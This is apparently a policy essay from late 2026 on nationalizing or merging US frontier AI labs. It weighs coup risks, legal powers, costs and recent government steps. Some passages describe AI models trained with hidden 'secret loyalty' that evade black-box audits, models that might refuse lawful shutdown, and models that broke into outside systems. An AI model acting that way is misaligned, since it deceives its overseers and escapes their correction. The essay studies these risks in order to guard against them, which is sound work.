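At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the former director Helen Toner gave a reason closer to Aschenbrenner's concern. She said the board had objected to Altman's "resistance of board oversight" as well as his lack of candor, Fortune (2026) reported. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, confirmed he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later signed the letter supporting Altman's return because he feared the company would be destroyed.

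The board was therefore not trying to stop a dangerous AI system. But since the directors could not remove an executive they distrusted, they would probably have struggled to stop a training run that staff and investors wanted to finish.

The US government has passed a comparable test. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander of the United Nations forces in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy. Many Americans were furious, but the army obeyed. This is good evidence that a president could remove the director of a national AGI project, but weak evidence that anyone could stop a president from misusing the project.

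The labs have changed how they are governed since 2023. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has a special share that lets it control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. But according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and so supervise themselves. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. An independent trust can appoint most of its directors, while its founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could refuse when the company's mission and its profits conflict. Neither company's arrangement has yet faced a public test as severe as the one in 2023.

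### What a merger would take away

In their Forethought note, Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to concentrate power. It would remove the other American labs, which have the skill to find wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. If a lab trained its model to give customers advice that quietly benefited the lab, for example, a competitor could discover this and make it public. After a merger, few people outside the project would know how to look, and the project would have the chips and researchers of all its former rivals.

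The public would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing companies need to sell good products quickly and cheaply, but a single project could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to rivals. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking of systems far more capable than today's chatbots. If only the government had AI that could investigate corruption or run a legal defense better than any human team, its opponents would be at a severe disadvantage.

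Finally, the project would have closer ties to the presidency, because a president has limited time and can work more closely with one lab than with five. Those ties would give the project access to the government's other resources and give the president more influence over the AI, leaving neither independent enough to restrain the other.

How much a merger adds to these dangers depends on how many companies would survive without one. Hadshar and Davidson expect rising costs to reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs each company $1 trillion to develop and brings in $3 trillion in total, two companies could split the income equally and each make a profit of $500 billion.

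One company could still pull far ahead, which is the danger Cotra describes. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading company sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing as its best (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips). Cotra would make companies sell any model they use internally, but she warns that keeping several companies level would leave each less time for safety work. A merger avoids this conflict by giving up on spreading power among developers.

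### A coup with fewer accomplices

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Crowds gathered outside, and some soldiers and commanders were slow to carry out their orders. Within hours, 190 lawmakers got into the chamber and voted to end martial law. Yoon's attempt failed partly because he depended on people who were reluctant to cooperate.

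AI could remove this safeguard, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report for Forethought. If machines could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without persuading many people to help. The report describes three dangers:

- Open loyalty. A leader replaces staff who might refuse an illegal order with AI systems that obey him or her.
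- Secret loyalty. Somebody trains an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to work normally for everybody else.
- Exclusive access. A few people have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at designing weapons, hacking or planning a takeover.

Aschenbrenner fears a chief executive with an automated staff, but a president with an automated army would pose the same danger, because neither would need people to cooperate. Aschenbrenner prefers the government to the labs partly because of long-standing checks such as military officers refusing illegal orders, and an automated army would remove that check.

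Secret loyalty in a model would be especially hard to stop. The model might give prosecutors, election officials and military planners excellent advice for years, but slant it whenever the interests of whoever it secretly served were involved. If developers used the model to help train its successors, it could pass on its loyalty, perhaps eventually to the systems that control weapons. *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on protecting models from tampering, reports that more than 60% of US federal employees already use AI every day. According to the paper, today's models can't scheme for someone this flexibly, but that could change in the near future.

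In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a covert loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed it, while checks of the training data could reveal it. This weakens the argument that competing labs would expose a secret loyalty, because they can usually question each other's models but cannot see the training data. Congress could give independent inspectors access to that data whether there was one developer or several. Having several labs offers another protection, because officials could compare advice from different companies' models, and one person would find it harder to corrupt all of them.

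*AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against a coup from the start.

### The danger of winning

Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race to superintelligence could end democracy in the United States. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, as supporters of a race assume, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country. Those people might run a company, a national project or part of the security services. The survival of democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

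They think a race makes this worse because the government would have to develop the system quickly and secretly, with no time for public debate about who should control it. They doubt that courts and legislatures could restrain anyone with so much power, and suggest that the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

Supporters of a race can answer that Chinese control would be worse. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if the country remained democratic, but they question whether it would. Their argument also applies to private labs, since a company that won the race would have the same power and no duty to hold elections. Like the rest of their case, the argument is weaker if superintelligence arrives gradually.

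### Which checks would remain

| Check | Several private labs | One national project |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Labs can sue the government, and other people can sue the labs | Secrecy makes it hard for anyone to prove harm |
| Congress | Can pass laws and question executives, but does not control the labs' budgets | Controls the budget, but depends on the project for information |
| Rival labs | Can test one another's products and hire one another's staff | None in the United States |
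| Staff | Can resign and join a competitor | Can resign or strike, but have no other American frontier lab to join |
| Press | Can test products and interview staff | Depends heavily on leaks, and the sources may go to prison |
| Customers | Can change suppliers | Have one supplier, if it sells to them at all |

The Pentagon could not silence Anthropic in 2026 partly because the company was free to sue. Ordinary citizens would find it harder to challenge a secret project. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against a government surveillance program because the lawyers, journalists and activists who sued could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People harmed by a classified AI system might have the same difficulty.

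A merger would give Congress some power over AGI development, because lawmakers would have to approve the national project's budget, whereas private labs can raise money from investors. But the project might not need Congress's money for long if it could sell AI services around the world.

Voters can replace a president after four years, but they cannot vote out a company's chief executive. This is a reason to prefer government control if AI develops slowly. If the transition from AGI to superintelligence takes one year, most of it could happen between elections.

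Having several labs wouldn't by itself stop a president from misusing AI, as the Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI suggests, but it would leave people outside the government with advanced AI of their own.

### Limits on a project's power

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a national project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project would publish its findings on what its models could do and how dangerous they were. The law could also stop it from making money, buying advertisements, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians.

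These limits would make it harder to turn AI into other kinds of power. A project that couldn't earn money would have to keep asking Congress for it, and one that couldn't own media companies would have less influence over what people heard about its work.

Since Hadshar and Davidson wrote their note in 2024, it has become clearer that pre-training is only part of the danger. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 applied to reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pre-training. Private companies could start racing again if they did this later training, but if the project did it, the project would have much more power than Hadshar and Davidson intended.

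Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that the limits would last. A company that stops serving its customers may go bankrupt, but a project with no competitors would serve them only because a policy required it to, and a later government could change the policy. They have not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its rules, though they list this among the points on which they could be wrong.

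Some limits would be harder to undo than others. The project's leaders could stop publishing reports or cut off customers whenever they chose, but they could not easily take back model weights that private companies already had. Sharing weights would reduce the security that supporters hope to gain from a merger, however, because every company with a copy would be another target for spies. The project could lower that risk by sharing only older models, but if research were going ten times faster than today, a six-month-old model would be as far behind as a five-year-old model is now.

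Developers could also build limits into the AI. Cotra proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking that nobody has secretly trained them to do otherwise. Katzke and Futerman compare AI models to soldiers, who should refuse illegal orders. Models that refuse such orders could restore some of the protection that a leader removes by replacing people with machines.

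Even if the AI were required to obey the law, somebody would have to decide what the law meant. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. An AI that accepted the government's interpretation of the law would have helped the CIA do it, while one that followed its own interpretation might have refused. But an AI that follows its own interpretation could also refuse a lawful order to shut down. Protecting democracy from a project's leaders in this way may therefore make loss of control more likely, unless the AI can reliably distinguish refusing to do harm from resisting correction.

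The best time to impose any of these limits would be at the start, while the project still needed money from Congress, chips from private companies and researchers who could refuse to join. A project that could earn its own income and automate its own research would have less reason to accept new limits.

### Thierer's free-market objection

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer objects to government ownership even when it falls far short of a merger. He thinks that if the government owns part of the AI industry, officials will choose which companies and ideas succeed. Companies, he argues, will then focus on pleasing politicians, and new competitors will struggle to enter the market. He also expects this to weaken the United States against China.

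One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airline routes and fares. President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of it in the late 1970s. Kahn concluded that the board protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he worked with Congress to do so.

Thierer also worries about free speech. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he fears that a government with similar influence over an AI company could control the output of the company's models. He points out that Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organization, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI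 could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

These examples show that officials use their economic power for political purposes, which is a serious objection to a project that would supply everybody's AI. They are less relevant to the danger that a company might become too powerful for the government to restrain, because an airline that could overcharge passengers still had no means of overthrowing Congress. Thierer would address concerns about AI with broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. He criticizes licensing and extensive reviews, so someone who accepts his whole argument would also reject the approval body that Hadshar and Davidson prefer to a merger.

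### People outside the United States

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and would have no vote on how an American project used superintelligence. They have no vote on how American companies use AI either, but they can choose among competing products, and their governments can set conditions for selling those products. If a single project refused to supply a country, no other American developer could take its place.

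Other governments already have little say. When the leading American companies signed their voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, governments of the Global South could only "watch from the sidelines", according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026).

Aschenbrenner responds to this concern by proposing two agreements, one with close allies and one with a wider group of countries. Foreign governments can negotiate such terms more easily with Washington than with several companies. But nobody could make a country with a decisive military advantage keep its promises.

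Britain's experience with the Quebec Agreement, which Aschenbrenner uses as a model, is discouraging. Roosevelt and Churchill kept the 1943 agreement secret, so most members of Congress did not know about it when they passed the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which cut Britain off from most American nuclear research. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right to veto American use of the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but an ally shut out of a superintelligence project might not have six years to catch up.

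## Could the US government do it, and how close has it come?

A president could put heavy pressure on the frontier labs under existing law, but would almost certainly need Congress's approval to merge them, because no current law clearly allows it. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down the best-known attempt by a president to take over an industry without Congress's permission.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

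Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the government could steer industry towards military needs. The act's definition of national defense now includes energy, space and critical infrastructure, so government lawyers could easily argue that it covers AI. Four of its powers matter most here:

- Priorities. Officials can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before commercial ones. The USCC wanted to use this power to speed up supplies for AI.
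- Allocation. Officials can decide who gets scarce goods. They can tell a chipmaker to reserve part of its output, to deliver chips to a particular customer, or to limit how many any customer receives.
- Information. Officials can make companies answer questions about their industry. President Biden relied on this power in 2023 when he required labs to report large training runs.
- Voluntary agreements. Competing companies can make joint plans with the government's approval, and the act gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. The emergency agency FEMA used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

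The power to allocate chips could do the most to create a single project. If a president ordered Nvidia to send all its newest chips to one developer, the other labs could keep running their existing models, but they would soon fall behind, and many of their researchers would probably leave for the favored lab. The government would then have something close to a national project without buying any shares.

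But the act limits this power. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, a president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. Presidents have rarely used allocation since the Cold War, though FEMA used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. Judges might also doubt that Congress meant to let presidents use a power over scarce goods to reorganize an industry worth trillions of dollars. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that regulators need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of such importance. Lawyers would argue over whether this rule restricts a president acting for national defense.

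A priority order could plausibly cover access to an AI model, as a service, but the Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the company could have argued that it had never offered a version of Claude without restrictions. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court decided the question. A company may also refuse to supply something that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. That exception might protect the powerful models that labs use only internally, which a national project would want most. The department could change both exceptions, however, because they are its own rules.

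People who worry mainly about racing may find voluntary agreements the most useful part of the act. Labs could agree to limit how fast they develop AI, for example, with less fear of an antitrust case. The attorney general would first have to find that no plan less harmful to competition would work. An agreement would help labs that want to slow down together, but it could not bind a lab that refused to join.

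When it passed in 1950, the act allowed the government to seize property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Ackerman, the columnist who wants the state to take the labs without paying, wrote in November 2026 that the act "can be the lever of victory". It would give the government influence over the labs' chips and contracts, but not ownership of the labs.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to do this.

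Congress had passed two laws that let the government take industrial property under certain conditions, and Truman had used neither. His lawyers said the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, was too slow. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a general power to seize plants during labor disputes.

In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. A president who merged the labs by decree could argue that Congress had been silent. The companies would reply that Congress had already decided how the government should direct industry in an emergency and had not included forced mergers. Truman lost in the middle of a war, so fear of China would probably not be enough to save such a decree.

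The Selective Service Act of 1948, the other law that Truman ignored, still lets the president take over a company's plant, for fair compensation, if the company refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote this with factories in mind, but government lawyers might try to apply it to data centers. Even so, the power wouldn't help a president merge labs that had filled their orders.

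Congress could authorize a merger, as it did for railroads. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a 1916 law, and a federal agency ran the competing lines as one system. Congress then guaranteed the owners an annual payment based on their recent earnings, and they got their railroads back in March 1920.

The railroad takeover is in some ways a closer precedent than the Manhattan Project, because the government combined existing competitors instead of building something new. Returning AI labs to their owners would be harder than returning the railroads, because after 26 months of combined operation, each lab's engineers would know the others' secrets and its old models would be obsolete.

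### What the labs would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and courts usually set the price at market value. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion when its first day of stock trading ended on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Earlier that month, investors had valued OpenAI, which is still private, at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

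The government would therefore have to pay about $3 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI, which is roughly a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year and around 40% of annual federal spending. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, would add $1.95 trillion, but that price includes rockets and satellites that most taxpayers would see no reason to buy. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group have no share price of their own because they are parts of larger companies. If the AI businesses of Google, Meta and SpaceX were together worth as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, which is only a guess, the total would be about $6 trillion.

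The price could change greatly while Congress debated it. On November 19 alone, Anthropic's value rose from $1.5 trillion to $2.01 trillion before falling back.

A purchase would also differ from ordinary spending, because the government would own businesses with large revenues. Borrowing $3 trillion at 4% interest would cost $120 billion a year, which the labs' profits might one day cover. But a project that stopped selling its models, or paused for a year to work on safety, would lose much of the income that justified the price, and taxpayers would have to cover more of the interest.

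Owning most of the shares in Anthropic or OpenAI might not give the government control, because Anthropic's founders keep a majority of the votes and OpenAI's foundation controls its board. Congress would have to take over these rights too. Ackerman acknowledges that France made huge payments when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. American courts would almost certainly order the government to pay too, though Congress could reduce the bill by paying only for temporary control, as it did with the railroads.

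### Control without purchase

In August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis published *Soft Nationalization*. They thought that, for legal, political and practical reasons, the government was unlikely to combine the labs into one project. They expected officials to use many separate powers over the labs, add more as national security concerns grew, and take full ownership only as a last resort.

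Here is one way this could happen, using powers that the government already has or has used elsewhere:

1. The Pentagon makes strict security and staff vetting a condition of its contracts.
2. Officials ask to test each new model before its release.
3. In return for permits or contracts, a lab gives the government a "golden share", which lets officials veto certain decisions. The government already has one in U.S. Steel.
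4. A president declares advanced chips scarce and starts deciding which labs receive them.
5. Antitrust officials let a struggling lab merge with a stronger one.

By the fourth step, the government would decide who could train a frontier model, although every lab would still have its own shareholders and chief executive. None of the steps would need trillions of dollars from Congress.

Soft nationalization is easier to carry out than a merger, but it has weaknesses that matter for safety. Because each step is small, Congress might never vote on the whole arrangement, so nobody would have to decide who could stop a training run or who would check the government's work. The controlled labs might also keep racing each other.

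### What the government did in 2025 and 2026

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department would combine its supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research in fields such as energy and materials. In December, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the program left the labs independent and aimed to speed up science rather than make AI development safer.

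The military also preferred to have several suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The agreements gave the government some influence over the companies, but they were for military use and did not combine the companies' research.

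Like Sam Altman, Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has talked openly about government control. He said in early June that he had been telling other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Lichtenberg (2026) reported this in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* and found that Karp was worried about public anger. Companies were laying off workers and giving AI as the reason, and Karp thought this made people more willing to support a takeover. His warning was about jobs and politics, so it lends little support to the safety case.

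On June 2, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. The administration kept the details of the review confidential, and in September a group of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish them. Advance testing could help with safety, but outsiders could not judge these reviews without knowing what the reviewers looked for.

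### The argument over public shares

On the day of Trump's order, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. His bill would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans. At the November valuations, half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth $1.5 trillion. The companies would probably sue, arguing that a tax this large is a seizure without payment.

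Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, which he called "a beautiful thing". The libertarian Cato Institute estimated that his administration already held stakes in about 20 private companies. Officials and AI executives had discussed having the companies voluntarily give the government shares, an idea Altman first took to Trump in early 2025, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. By July, Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Stakes of that size in Anthropic and OpenAI would together be worth about $150 billion, but 5% of the votes would not let the government stop a training run.

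David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the Sanders bill, arguing that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening. He thought conservatives should fear a central government AI even more than a digital currency issued by the central bank, because officials could use the AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and reward people for approved behavior.

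This is a strong objection to a single project but a weaker one to a 5% stake. Much depends on whether the government's shares carry votes. A fund without votes could pay dividends but couldn't dictate what a company's AI should say. Sanders wants the votes to let the government block decisions that would harm Americans, but Sacks fears officials would use them to control what people read.

The Sanders bill could reduce commercial racing without merging any labs. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes safer when each team cares less about losing. The directors of a fund that owned half of every lab would have little reason to care which one finished first, and they could press all the labs to wait. Economists disagree about how much shared ownership weakens competition in other industries, such as airlines.

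But voters who received dividends might resist a pause. Trump hoped that sharing the profits would make AI more popular. He said that if Americans benefited from its success, "they're going to like it better".

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After AI models broke into outside computer systems over the summer, the administration asked the companies to police themselves. The White House Accord of September 29 is the government step most clearly based on safety. The companies agreed to audits and promised to keep their models from hacking other systems and to meet regularly to set common standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

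Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text mentions that laws might follow.

On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines for these promises, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their progress by the end of January. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but the government has announced no penalty for missing them.

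On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members, who include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who accused Anthropic of being a security risk. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

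The task force adopted its charter on October 15, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report on cyber and biological risks and on "model control and accountability". They include officials responsible for intelligence, defense technology and competition law, so they have the connections to organize a national project if Trump wanted one. So far they have only coordinated policy, and Trump said their main purpose was to keep America in the lead.

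The table compares these steps, along with the two main proposals for public ownership.

| Step or proposal | Does it merge the labs? | Does it give the state control? | Does it rest on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No | Only over the government's own research | No |
| Military agreements, May 2026 | No | Some, through contracts | No |
| Model reviews, June 2026 | No | Very little, since companies can decline | Partly |
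| Sanders's bill, June 2026 | No | Yes, through half the shares | Partly, though mainly on sharing profits |
| Talk of small public stakes, June and July 2026 | No | Very little | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No | Not so far | Partly |
| Ackerman's proposal, October 2026 | Not necessarily | Yes, through full ownership | Partly, along with jobs and freedom |

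Only one step is justified mainly by safety, and it gives the government no control. The proposals that would give the government the most control are mainly meant to serve other purposes. None of these measures would merge the labs.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The later date is two years away, but enough has happened to judge parts of the forecast.

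| What he expected | The record in December 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI alone were earning at a rate of about $73 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026 | Probably right |
| AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028 | Employment of the youngest American software developers had fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak by mid-2026 | On course |
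| An alarming event occurs | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached systems outside their tests | Right |
| Washington asks in 2026 or 2027 whether it needs a Manhattan Project | The USCC proposed one in 2024, but by 2026 officials were discussing shares and self-policing | Partly right |
| The labs merge into a government-led project | No merger is under way | No sign yet |
| Researchers move to a secure site | They still work for separate companies | No sign yet |
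| Congress provides trillions of dollars, and allies join | Neither has happened | No sign yet |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. For example, young developers might have lost jobs for reasons other than AI. Still, Aschenbrenner has predicted the technology and the alarm it would cause much better than he has predicted the government's response.

Frightening events came in 2026, and within about three months the government responded with a voluntary agreement. That response looks nothing like the rush of Covid spending that Aschenbrenner used as a comparison.

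Aschenbrenner could reply that the incidents of 2026 did little damage, and that he always expected officials to start slowly. This is a reasonable defense, but it means that almost nothing the government does before the deadline could count against his forecast. Better evidence for the forecast would be a request to Congress for money to build AGI, an order allocating chips to one developer, or a secure site shared by several labs. None of these had appeared by early December.

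### Is a single project inevitable?

Some people think it is pointless to argue about whether the United States should have a single project, because one will come anyway. They expect that development will become too expensive for more than one organization, that one lab will pull far ahead of the others, or that governments will insist on controlling such a powerful technology.

Rising costs will probably reduce the number of frontier labs, but they would leave just one only in fairly unusual circumstances. Suppose developing AGI costs each lab F, and all the labs together can earn R from it. If n labs share that income equally, they can all cover their costs as long as R/n is at least F. Two labs can therefore survive unless F is more than half of R. In Hadshar and Davidson's example, F is only a third of R.

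Price competition could lower R and make it harder for a second lab to survive. For now, though, investors are willing to fund several labs. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, breaking the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set five months earlier.

A runaway leader, the danger that Cotra describes, is a more serious possibility. But companies narrow the gaps between them by copying one another through distillation and hiring one another's staff. If one lab did pull ahead, it would be a private monopoly, and the government would have to decide whether to take it over, break it up or regulate it.

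The argument from state interest fits nuclear weapons well. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on the material used to make them, and no private company has owned a bomb since. Supporters of the inevitability claim think superintelligence would be at least as important to national security, so no government would leave it in private hands for long.

Electricity and computing had great military value too, but both stayed mostly private in the United States. Private utilities supply about 70% of American electricity customers, and state governments regulate their prices. Britain and France nationalized their electricity companies in the 1940s. Since these countries had the same technology, politics must explain much of the difference in ownership.

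The US government was deeply involved in early computing: the Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and the military was among the main buyers of early computer chips. Even so, it left the industry in private hands and sometimes helped spread the technology. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required the telephone company AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to other American companies.

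These examples don't settle the matter, because neither electricity nor a 1950s computer could have overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. If officials come to believe that superintelligence could do so, they may treat it more like the atomic bomb.

Yet the government did not rely on a single developer even for nuclear weapons. Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with it. Officials who took control of AI might likewise want two rival teams, especially if they feared losing to China.
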